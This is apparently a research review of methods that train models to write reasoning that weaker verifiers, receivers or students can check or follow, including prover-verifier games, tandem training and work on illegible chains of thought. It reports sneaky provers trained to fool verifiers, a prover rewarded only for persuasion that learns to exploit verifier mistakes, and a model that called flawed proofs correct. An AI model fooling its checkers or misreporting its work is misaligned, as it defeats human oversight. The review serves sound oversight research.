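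Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them in three ways. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's computing power. Two of the three still worked until the fifth round against a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's computing power.

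### Rewarding only persuasion

In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for its score from the verifier. This is a purer test of whether learning to convince a weaker checker makes a model a better solver, because the prover's reward no longer depends directly on whether its answer is correct.

The prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. The researchers let each round run until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data. In later rounds, accuracy usually took longer to collapse. With some verifiers, it no longer collapsed within the 8,000 steps the researchers allowed.

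Larger verifiers also led to higher peak accuracy. This suggests that persuasion is a useful goal only to the extent that the verifier can tell right from wrong, and that a stronger verifier does this better. The verifiers had learned from solutions labelled right or wrong, so the prover still benefited indirectly from known answers. In the pilot study, this training did not make people measurably better at judging the solutions.

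### Leaving the explanation to a separate model

Kim and Lee propose avoiding the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only for correctness, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working so that a verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong. The translator takes the prover's role in the game and has a helpful and a sneaky version.

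The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and the verifier started from the even smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows their accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver after correctness-only training | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in a version of the original game | 22.3% |

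Translation reduced the number of problems solved by about one out of 1,024. The original game produced only about a quarter of the improvement that correctness-only training did, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. However, Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm, and they gave the sneaky prover the right answer so that it could avoid it. They also stopped the original game after four rounds, because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one, whereas the translator trained for eight. Their verifier had about a fifth as many weights as their prover, so the two were probably much closer in ability than in most of OpenAI's runs.

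The original game's prover may also have been less accurate because it had to solve the problem in the same text that the verifier read, while the translator started from working that the solver had already written. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of scratch space could be another main cause of the tax. To test this, researchers could let the prover work privately before writing its solution. If its accuracy then matched the solver's, the need for a checkable solution would not be what had lowered it.

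Kirchner and colleagues had raised the same possibility. They trained the model to show its working legibly, which may have limited its accuracy, and suggested that a second model could turn the working into a readable solution. They therefore thought their measurement might overstate how much accuracy a model must lose for its solutions to be legible.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but this doesn't always make a solution easier to check. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the helpful translation lists 42 books for yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 for today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but gives the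 answer as 126. To tell which is right, a reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and then add the numbers.

A separate translator can't make the solver reason better, because the solver has finished training before the translator starts. This protects the solver's accuracy, but it also keeps the solver from learning anything from the weaker verifier.

### Later experiments

Several later studies use a prover and a verifier, but they mostly measure something other than the prover's solo accuracy. Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o to help the smaller GPT-4o mini decide whether computer programs were correct. The researchers had inserted a small bug into half of the programs. In the two best versions of this prover-verifier game, the verifier was around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The researchers did not test whether GPT-4o itself had become better at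 programming.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learns to write mathematical proofs, with a trained verifier's score as part of its reward. The model also assesses its own proof, and it gets more reward for admitting an error than for wrongly claiming to be right. The researchers added this self-assessment because the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier had found problems. The verifier is meant to judge proofs accurately, and the method doesn't require it to be weaker than the prover. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies tandem training, in which a weaker model writes parts of the solution instead of judging it.

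In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested more recent models without training them. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, and the prover may change its answer in response. The questions were 198 graduate-level science problems from the GPQA Diamond test.

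*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which draws on these experiments, reports counts that let readers compare the prover's answers before and after the conversation.

| Prover | Weaker verifier | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 151 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 153 | 154 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 190 | 187 |

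Answering a weaker model's challenges didn't make the provers more accurate. Sedoc and colleagues didn't expect it to. They describe the method as a way to decide which answers to trust. When Haiku accepted an answer that Sonnet had never changed, the answer was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for other answers.

The verifier's approval can also be misleading. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the answers Haiku accepted without a change were right 15.2% of the time, compared with about 22% for the rest. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged answers on subjects it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all.

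GPT-5.4 may have benefited from the verifier before their conversation began. It got 144 of the 198 questions right when asked directly. When it had to support its answers with checkable claims, it got 153 right before the verifier had responded. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it could come from expecting a challenge or just from having to break the argument into separate claims. Asking for the same list of claims with no verifier would help separate these explanations.

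## Does training a model so that a weaker one can follow it raise its own accuracy?

Training a model so that a weaker one can follow it does not raise its own accuracy by much, on the evidence so far. In most experiments, a model trained so that another could use its reasoning was about as accurate on its own as a model trained only for right answers. The prover-verifier game did worse, leaving OpenAI's model about 20 points less accurate than correctness-only training did. One group of researchers found small gains on several tests with less computation, but with a different model, the same method improved accuracy less than correctness-only training did. None of these experiments compared a weaker follower with an equally capable one.

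In these experiments, the other model has to use the reasoning, by applying it to similar problems, finishing a half-written solution or writing part of the solution itself. A verifier, which reads and scores a finished solution, may give a high score to one that only looks right. But a model that builds on a wrong step will probably end up with a wrong answer.

### Training on a student's exam results

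Ning and colleagues used a student's exam results not only to choose among finished answers but also to train the teacher. The teacher, LLaMA3-8B, wrote 32 solutions to each of 1,564 mathematics problems. Half of a solution's score depended on whether its answer was right, and half on how well a student did on similar problems after reading it. The researchers paired solutions whose scores differed by more than 0.3. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains the teacher to make the higher-scoring solution in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

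The exam scores can distinguish between two solutions that both reach the right answer. Suppose one solution to the Shawna problem squares 3, another multiplies Aliya's age by three, and both end in 45. If a student gets a fifth of the exam answers right after reading the first solution and all of them right after reading the second, the solutions score 0.6 and 1.0. That difference is large enough to use the pair in training. With correctness scores alone, both solutions would score 1, and comparing them would not help train the teacher.

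The teacher answered 145 of 500 test problems correctly (29.0%) before training, 152 (30.4%) after training on correctness scores alone, and 161 (32.2%) after training on both kinds of score.

A lead of nine problems could easily be due to chance. With 500 problems and a success rate of about 30%, the standard error of each score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If the two trained models had been tested on different problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, which is larger than the 1.8-point difference. Testing them on the same problems makes the comparison more precise, but a nine-problem lead would be statistically reliable only if the models disagreed, with one right and the other wrong, on about 20 problems or fewer. Two separately trained models that each fail most of the test would probably disagree more often.

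Even if the gain is real, it may have come from information that the exams gave the teacher and the correctness scores did not, since marking the exams required the right answers to similar problems. The teacher and student were both LLaMA3-8B, so the experiment didn't test whether a weaker student helps.

### Rewarding solutions that another model can finish

The most direct evidence of a gain comes from Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*. The model they train writes a complete solution. They cut the solution off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and give the beginning to a second model, the receiver, which writes the rest. The receiver stays fixed during training.

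The trained model earns 0.1 if its own answer is right and 1.0 if the receiver's answer is right, plus a reward for correct formatting. Leaving formatting aside, a solution can therefore earn four amounts:

- 1.1 if both answers are right
- 1.0 if only the receiver's answer is right
- 0.1 if only the trained model's own answer is right
- 0 if both are wrong

Under correctness-only training, a solution to the Shawna problem that correctly finds her age, 9, but then gives 5 × 9 as 36 earns nothing, the same as one that is wrong from the first line. If the cut falls just before that last multiplication, the receiver will probably get 45, and the solution earns 1.0. The model therefore gets credit for a good beginning even when it makes a mistake at the end. It also loses most of the reward for a right answer if the receiver can't follow the beginning.

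In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen2.5-3B as the receiver. The receiver was almost certainly weaker, since it came from the same family and had less than half as many weights. They trained on 3,000 of the harder problems in a standard mathematics collection and compared the result with correctness-only training on the same problems. The table gives the average accuracy of single answers, as percentages.

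| Test | Number of problems | Before training | Correctness-only training | Training with the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 40 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 30 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 448 | 32.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

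Training with the receiver scored higher on all five tests, though some of the leads are tiny. The 3.2-point lead on AIME is about one problem, and the 0.7-point lead on AMC is less than a third of a problem. The lead on GSM8K amounts to 34 problems, too many to be explained by the choice of test problems. It could still reflect luck in training, because Lee and colleagues report only one training run for each method.

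The MATH-500 result is uncertain for another reason. One of the paper's tables gives 76.2% for correctness-only training and another gives 76.8%. Using the second figure would shrink the advantage from 0.8 points to 0.2.

### Faster learning and more consistent answers

The clearer advantage is in how quickly the model learned. After 40 training steps, the model trained with the receiver had reached 76.2% on MATH-500, compared with 74.5% for the model trained only for correctness, which needed 100 steps to reach 76.2%. Running the receiver added about 7% to the computation in each step. Even with that included, Lee and colleagues found that correctness-only training used 2.3 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

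The model's answers also became more consistent. When Lee and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each MATH-500 problem, the model was right on 81.2% of problems before training, 80.2% after correctness-only training and 83.8% after training with the receiver. With 64 answers, the advantage over correctness-only training was only 2.0 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 3.6.

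Correctness-only training also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, while training with the receiver left it almost unchanged. Before training, at least one of the model's 64 answers was right on 95.2% of the MATH-500 problems. This fell to 92.2% after correctness-only training and to 95.0% after training with the receiver.

It is less clear whether the individual steps improved. Lee and colleagues print one pair of solutions to the same problem, both with the right answer. The solution from the model trained only for correctness contains an inconsistent step and the other does not, but a single chosen pair can't show how common such steps are.

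### Does the receiver have to be weaker?

Lee and colleagues repeated the training with two other receivers. With the even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 77.6%, slightly higher than with the original 3B receiver. But the original receiver led to better results when the final answer was chosen by a vote among the model's answers. With Llama3.2-3B, a model of similar size from another family, accuracy was 74.0%, three points lower than with the original receiver and also lower than after correctness-only training.

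These comparisons don't include a receiver as capable as the trained model, such as a frozen copy of it. A copy might work just as well, because it too would be more likely to reach the right answer from a good beginning than from a bad one. Any receiver also provides a second marked answer for each solution, so the trained model gets more feedback from the same number of solutions.

A weaker receiver could still have an advantage. A very capable receiver might solve the problem however badly the solution began, so good and bad beginnings would earn the same reward. They would also earn the same reward if the receiver were so weak that it failed whatever it read. The best receiver may be one that can solve the problem only with a good start, and how strong it needs to be would depend on the problems.

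Lee and colleagues also tested another model family, training Llama3.1-8B with Llama3.2-3B as the receiver. The model's solo accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 24.8% to 45.0%, but correctness-only training raised it to 50.0%, a legibility tax of 5 points. With voting among 64 answers, training with the receiver again did better, reaching 63.4% against 59.8% for correctness-only training. Across the two families, the method improved the consistency of a model's answers more reliably than the accuracy of a single answer.

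Changing the balance of rewards shows roughly how much the results vary. When the receiver's answer counted for a tenth as much as the model's own, accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.8%, lower than with no receiver. When the two counted equally, it was 77.0%. It would be odd for a small reward for being easy to follow to lower accuracy and a large one to raise it, so this 1.2-point difference may be mostly chance. The lead in the main experiment is smaller, at 0.8 points.

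### Taking turns at random

In tandem training, the model being trained (the senior) and a weaker, frozen model (the junior) write a solution together. A coin toss before each word decides which model writes it, so the handoffs are unpredictable. If the final answer is right, the whole solution earns the reward.

Here is an example based on a school mathematics problem. Julie spends 8 dollars on green lettuce and 6 dollars on red lettuce, and both cost 2 dollars a pound. How many pounds does she buy? In this invented solution, the senior wrote the words in bold and the junior wrote the rest:

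> **The lettuce** cost **8** + 6 = **14 dollars** in total, **so** Julie bought 14 / **2 = 7** pounds.

If the senior had started with a shortcut that the junior couldn't follow, the junior would probably have continued it wrongly, and no part of the solution would have earned a reward. Training therefore pushes the senior to write steps that the junior can continue, and nobody has to define a clear step in advance.

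The method comes from chess. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hamade and colleagues (2024) trained a strong chess program to win alongside a weaker teammate, with random handoffs between them. Hamade and colleagues found that learning to win with a partner differs from learning to win alone. For example, an attack that works only if every later move is exact may suit a strong player but is a poor choice when a weaker player might make the next move.

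Tandem training might also improve the senior's own reasoning. West and colleagues compare it to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout often helps networks do better on new examples. Random interruptions by a junior might likewise lead a senior towards simpler methods that work more generally.

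### Giving up jargon

West and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics with two versions of Llama-2-7b. The senior had received extra training on such problems and got 39% of them right. The junior, an ordinary chat version, got 24%. The extra training had also taught the senior an odd notation, which the junior did not use, that repeats each calculation in double angle brackets, as in "8 + 6 = «8+6=14»14".

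The notation appeared in 99% of the senior's answers before tandem training and in none after 20 updates to its weights. It stayed at 99% when the researchers used the same reinforcement learning without a junior, so sharing the work made the senior drop it. When the junior wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched to that language.

But the senior's solo accuracy had fallen from 39% to 33% by the time the notation disappeared, and it fell further before levelling off. Training without a junior also lowered accuracy, from 40% to 34%, so the junior was probably not the main cause. West and colleagues suspect the cause was their simple training method, which used only correct solutions. Easier problems yield more correct solutions, so the senior gradually adapted to easy problems. When they also made the senior learn from failed solutions and gave less weight to the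 junior's words, accuracy fell much less and the notation still disappeared.

In another set of experiments, the senior and junior were the same chat model prompted in different languages. Its accuracy varied widely by language, with 24% of the problems right in English and 12% in Serbian. When the junior's language was the better one, the senior caught up with the junior. When the two started out equally accurate, they stayed that way, and when the senior started out ahead, it tended to get worse. The senior therefore improved only by following a *stronger* partner, switching to a language in which it could already solve more problems.

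### Tandem training on competition problems

Jiao and colleagues combined tandem training with the reinforcement learning that developers now use for reasoning models. The senior was Qwen3-4B and the junior was a frozen copy of it, so the two started as equals and the junior became the weaker one only as the senior improved. Unlike West and colleagues, they trained the senior only on the words it wrote itself.

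The researchers switched models between words instead of sentences because a senior could keep control of a solution by never finishing a sentence. Long formulas contain few word breaks, so the researchers also tossed the coin again after a long stretch without a break.

The training problems came from mathematics competitions, as did most of the 1,064 test problems. Jiao and colleagues measured how often at least one of four answers was right. For the shared-work score in the table, the senior and junior took turns writing one paragraph each. The last column gives this score as a percentage of the senior's solo score.

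| How the researchers trained the senior | Solo score | Score when sharing the work | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, best version | 55.56 | 52.40 | 94.3% |
| Correctness only, same number of steps as tandem training | 53.14 | 50.60 | 95.2% |
| Correctness only, small penalty for drifting from the junior | 55.24 | 52.09 | 94.3% |
| Correctness only, large penalty for drifting from the junior | 50.15 | 49.15 | 98.0% |
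| Tandem training | 54.85 | 54.74 | 99.8% |

The solo scores after tandem training and after the best correctness-only training differ by 0.7 points. Each has a standard error of about 2 points, so there is no sign of a real difference. The researchers chose which version of the tandem-trained senior to test by how well it worked with the junior, but chose the correctness-only version by its solo performance. This may have put tandem training at a slight disadvantage in the solo test.

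Tandem training helped when the two models shared the work. The senior trained only for correctness lost about 3 points when it took turns with the junior, while the tandem-trained senior lost almost nothing. Jiao and colleagues tested whether the tandem-trained senior's lead in shared work was statistically reliable on three sets of problems, and it was on all three. The lead was smaller when they chose the writer of each paragraph at random instead of having the models strictly alternate.

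After the same number of training steps, the tandem-trained senior working alone scored 1.7 points higher than the one trained only for correctness, even though it had learned from only about half the words in each solution. This could be a sign of faster learning, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but the difference is within the margin of error. Tandem training didn't save time, because both models had to run at every step. It took 9.4 hours to reach its best version after 120 steps, while correctness-only training took 7.8 hours to reach its best version after 200.

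A simpler way to keep a senior close to its junior is to penalize drift, which lowers the reward when the senior's wording differs too much from what the junior would have written. A small penalty changed little, but a large one made shared work go more smoothly and lowered the solo score by more than 5 points.

Jiao and colleagues cite research showing that part of reasoning models' improvement comes from the places where they differ most from the original model. A large penalty discourages all such differences, including the useful ones. Tandem training discourages only those that make the shared solution fail, which may be why it did not lower accuracy.

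### Clearer writing without better solving

Tandem training also changed how the senior wrote when it worked alone. It used more phrases that connect one step to the next, such as "That is" and "This gives", and fewer headings, bold labels and dividing lines than the senior trained only for correctness. Its text was also about 9% easier for the junior to predict, on average. Almost all of this difference came from steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works."

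People who make connections of this kind when explaining material to themselves tend to understand it better. The senior made its connections more explicit but did not solve more problems. It may have been making the same connections all along and only started writing them down, in which case its explanations improved without any change in its reasoning.

Success in shared work doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior, either. Jiao and colleagues point out that the pair may do well because the senior corrects the junior's mistakes, or because each works partly independently. The senior's solo scores show no sign that it got better at recovering from its own mistakes, though learning to recover from a partner's might be expected to help with that.

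In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a related method. They train a small model to alternate with a frozen copy of itself in longer stretches of reasoning, after which the copy writes the final answer. On 128 mathematics questions, a copy working alone was right 81.3% of the time. The pair was right 89.8% of the time, the same as a single model trained in the ordinary way. The main results are for pairs, so they don't show whether the trained model got better at solving problems alone. The researchers also used the same questions to choose which version of the trained model to test.

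### Training a model to teach

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a small model specifically as a teacher. They gave it both a problem and its solution, and trained it to write an explanation connecting the two. The reward was higher if a student model assigned the correct solution a higher probability after reading the explanation. It was lower if the explanation contained steps that the student model considered unlikely given only the question and the earlier steps. Without this penalty, the teacher could have earned a high reward by repeating the solution.

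The student used for these rewards was about the same size as the teacher, so it was not clearly weaker. Cetin and colleagues then trained new students on the teacher's explanations. The small students' average score on three mathematics and science tests rose from 39.2% to 49.5%. Similar students trained on edited reasoning from much larger models reached 46.6%.

Those scores are for the students. The teacher is always given the solution, so its training never requires it to solve a problem. However, the small students started from the same model as the teacher, so a copy of the original model became better at solving problems after training on explanations written by a trained version of itself. The students also saw the correct solutions, and the teacher had already learned from an existing collection of worked reasoning. Either could also have contributed to the gain.

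*SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a teacher, Qwen3-8B, to tutor a clearly weaker student, Qwen3-1.7B, and also tested the teacher's own problem solving. For each problem, the teacher privately worked out a solution, then tutored the student for up to ten turns without giving away the answer. Its reward was the improvement in the student's accuracy on that problem. The simulated students also had different preferences, such as wanting to compare two methods, and the teacher had to infer these from their replies.

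The training made the model a much better teacher. Students got 69.0% of the problems right after lessons from the trained teacher, compared with 48.6% after lessons from the original model and 36% with no teaching. The teacher's own score on a separate problem-solving test rose only from 92.1% to 93.2%. Other versions of the training produced scores between 92.0% and 92.9%, so the small rise may be due to chance.

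The training offered little opportunity for a larger gain. Xu and colleagues removed problems that the teacher couldn't solve, and rewarded its tutoring messages but not the solution it had prepared. The starting score of 92.1% also left little room to improve on the test. A better experiment would use problems that the teacher solves only some of the time, and compare the teacher with a model trained only for correctness using the same amount of computation.

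Teaching had mixed effects on the teacher's ability to judge others' solutions. Its score for telling whether a student's solution was correct rose slightly, from 70.6 to 73.5 out of 100, but its score for finding the first mistake in a solution fell from 37.1 to 30.3. A model that gets better at helping a weaker one may therefore get worse at locating mistakes, a skill it could have used to check its own reasoning.

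### Changes in solo accuracy

The table gives the percentage-point change in the trained model's accuracy when it works alone. West and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model before that training, so their figures don't show whether training only for correctness would have done better.

| Study | Model that used the reasoning | Compared with | Change in solo accuracy |
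|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Copy of the starting model | Training on correctness scores | +1.8, within sampling error |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen | Smaller model | Correctness-only training | +0.2 or +0.8 on MATH-500, and +0.7 to +3.2 on four other tests |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama | Smaller model | Correctness-only training | −5.0 |
| West and colleagues | Weaker model of the same size | Same model before training | −6 after 20 updates |
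| Jiao and colleagues | Copy of the starting model | Best correctness-only version | −0.7, within sampling error |
| Jiao and colleagues | Copy of the starting model | Correctness-only training for the same number of steps | +1.7, within sampling error |
| Liang and colleagues | Copy of the starting model | Correctness-only training | Main results are for pairs |
| Cetin and colleagues | Model of about the same size | Other ways of training students | Main results are for students |
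| Xu and colleagues | Much smaller model | Same model before training | +1.1 |

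## Do better reasoners write clearer reasoning?

Better reasoners don't reliably write clearer reasoning. In a comparison of 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker models, with some striking exceptions. Small models have also learned more from reasoning that people found hard to follow than from tidier versions of it. When researchers made models reason in a single language, accuracy fell in some experiments and rose in others.

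### Letting a weaker model finish the solution

Lee and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that another model could finish. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used a similar test to compare 12 existing models without training them further. Each model worked on the same 7,033 problems in competition mathematics, law-school logic and graduate-level science, which produced 84,396 chains of thought in total.

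The researchers cut each chain of thought at successive points and gave the part before each cut to two much smaller models, which tried to finish it. A large model's usefulness score is the smaller models' average accuracy across all the cuts. The score covers only problems that all the large models solved, so the smaller models never had to continue a chain of thought that ended in the wrong answer.

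Suppose one model solves the Shawna problem in four steps: Aliya is 3, Shawna is 9, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, and so he is 45. If a weak model fails after seeing only the first step but succeeds after each of the others, the solution scores 75%. Suppose another model spends two steps restating the question, then gives Shawna's age in the third and her father's in the fourth. If the weak model succeeds only after those last two steps, that solution scores 50%, although it is also correct.

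A model could score well just by stating the answer early, so Roytburg and colleagues ranked the models again using only the text before the right answer first appeared. The new rankings mostly agreed with the old ones, with an average correlation of 0.84.

### Accuracy, usefulness and length

The table lists the models from most to least accurate. The most useful model has rank 1 for usefulness, and the one with the shortest solutions has rank 1 for length.

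| Model | Accuracy | Usefulness rank | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
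| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness, meaning that more accurate models tended to be less useful. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern, as it was the most accurate model and the second least useful. Kimi-K2-Thinking is an exception, ranking third in accuracy and first in usefulness.

The reported range for the correlation, −0.42 to −0.36, is too narrow to allow for how much the result might change with a different set of models. The overall ranks in the table correlate at only about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance among 12 models. The published figure seems to treat each model's results in each subject separately.

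Length correlates more strongly with usefulness, at 0.68. The six most useful models also wrote the longest solutions. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens per solution, compared with 686 for Gemma-3-12B. Longer solutions may include more of the steps a weak model needs. But length doesn't explain the negative correlation between accuracy and usefulness, which was still −0.37 after the researchers adjusted for length.

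These are correlations among models that different companies trained in different ways. The GPT-OSS models, for example, write condensed reasoning, which may be why it is less useful to weaker models. Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences. In the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Gemma families, the more accurate of the two models ranked one or two places lower for usefulness. But DeepSeek's R1 was slightly more accurate than its smaller version and ranked seven places higher.

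Following a single model through training is a better test of whether learning to solve problems makes its reasoning less clear. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training only for correctness made solutions much harder to follow. The effect was smaller in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), where such training lowered an average legibility score by 2.1 points. The paper's method, which uses several listener models during training, kept the score high, at 94.1.

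### Clearer solutions and weak checkers

Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether complete solutions were right. Some of the wrong solutions came from problems that most of the large models had failed. To create the others, a larger model inserted a wrong answer partway through a correct solution and carried it through to the end.

In mathematics, weak checkers were more often right when they rejected solutions from models with high usefulness scores. With the small model Phi-3-Mini as the checker, the correlation between usefulness and the share of rejected solutions that were wrong was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Adjusting for length reduced these correlations to 0.84 and 0.48, and the 0.48 could be due to chance.

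The differences between models were large. On natural errors, the mean F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.80 out of 1 for Kimi-K2-Thinking's solutions. It was 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's solutions and 0.63 for those of the less accurate GPT-OSS-20B.

In logic, more useful reasoning went with fewer false accusations when the errors were inserted, but Phi-3-Mini didn't catch more of the errors. In graduate-level science, no benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for length. They think the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts, even when a solution set out its steps clearly. Sedoc and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their weaker verifier on Humanity's Last Exam.

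Developers also guide training with reward models, which score a model's answers. Roytburg and colleagues tested three of them on 1,761 problems that all 12 large models had solved, and found almost no relationship between the scores and how useful the reasoning was to weaker models. Training a model to raise these scores would therefore do little to make its reasoning more useful to weaker models.

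### Learning from reasoning that people find hard to follow

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) changed the reasoning that four small models learned from. They trained the models on questions about which events in a person's life happened at the same time. For instance, if someone worked at a bank from 2001 to 2006 and lived in Rome from 2003 to 2004, where did they work while living in Rome?

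The researchers trained separate copies of each model on four kinds of reasoning, always paired with right answers. The first kind was DeepSeek-R1's original chains of thought. GPT-4o-mini turned these into the second and third kinds, which were summaries of under 100 words and explanations meant to be easy to understand. The fourth kind came from a program that picked out the relevant facts and was always correct.

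They also asked 100 people to rate the reasoning, 25 for each kind. The table gives two of the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reasoning | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand | Accuracy of models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's original | 3.46 | 4.65 | Highest for three of the four models |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 | Usually in between |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 | Usually in between |
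| Correct reasoning from a program | 4.84 | 2.31 | Among the lowest for all four |

Except for Qwen3-8B, the models learned best from the reasoning that people found hardest to follow. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought to improve accuracy and should produce separate explanations for people.

The experiment doesn't show that confusing text is better for learning, because DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was also longer and R1 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. The summaries may have left out steps that a small model needed, while the program's reasoning gave little beyond the relevant facts. A fairer test would train one model on R1's reasoning and another on a clearer version with all the same steps.

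The models in this experiment also learned from reasoning that something else had written. They didn't have to make their own reasoning clear to a reader, so the experiment can't show whether having to write clearly makes a model reason worse.

### Explanations made of random words

Training a model on explanations gives it more text to learn from, which could help even if the text explains nothing. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing real explanations with random words.

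Mistral-7B, a small model, was trained to rate conversations for how natural the replies sounded, how fully they answered the question and whether they stayed on topic. One version learned from ratings alone and another from ratings with explanations. A typical explanation might be that a reply sounded unnatural because it repeated phrases and didn't match the user's tone.

Training on explanations as well as ratings helped for all three qualities on all six collections of conversations. In one test, the models rated the naturalness of 500 conversations that human experts had also rated. Adding explanations reduced the average squared error by about a third, from 0.0175 to 0.0117.

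The researchers then made several kinds of meaningless text. One used random dictionary words. Another used words drawn at random from all the real explanations, so a conversation's "explanation" might contain "repetitive" and "tone" even if neither applied to it.

Real explanations worked best. Words drawn from other explanations were better than no explanation, but random dictionary words did not reliably help. So some of the benefit of explanations doesn't depend on their making sense.

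Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words prevent overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The model trained only on ratings often began to overfit after one pass through the examples. But this can't be the whole reason, because random dictionary words should prevent overfitting equally well, yet they helped less than words from the explanations. Seeing relevant vocabulary may also have helped the model learn which features of a conversation to consider.

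Meaningless text may be a worse substitute for an explanation in solving a mathematics problem than in rating a conversation, because mathematics takes more step-by-step reasoning, and a later step may use a number from an earlier one. Still, an experiment that compares explanations only with silence can't show how much of the improvement comes from what the explanations say.

### When a model's own reasoning stops making sense

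Models also produce strange text of their own. A contributor to *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. The contributor doubts that this is an efficient code, since such a code would not need to repeat a word, and thinks it more likely that o3's language drifted during training because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person.

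Researchers often use other models to measure how common illegible reasoning is. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had an AI judge look for meaningless passages. *CLORE* (2026) averages three judges' estimates of how much of a solution is garbled or irrelevant. The judges' instructions include a reminder that a solution can contain illegible reasoning and still reach the right answer.

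But a judge can't tell from the text alone whether a strange passage helped the model. Researchers can find out more by stopping a model from writing a certain kind of text and checking whether its accuracy falls. The clearest tests of this kind used models that switch between languages.

### Making a model stick to one language

DeepSeek's R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. A 200-word chain of thought with 20 words in another language would get a reward of 0.9.

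*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a smaller model. The reward kept the model in one language, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Accuracy with the reward was about the same in mathematics but slightly lower in programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable text.

*Think Natively* (2025) describes a similar reward for reasoning in the language of the question. Removing the reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. The reward may have lowered accuracy by making the model work in languages it knew less well, not by making it write more clearly.

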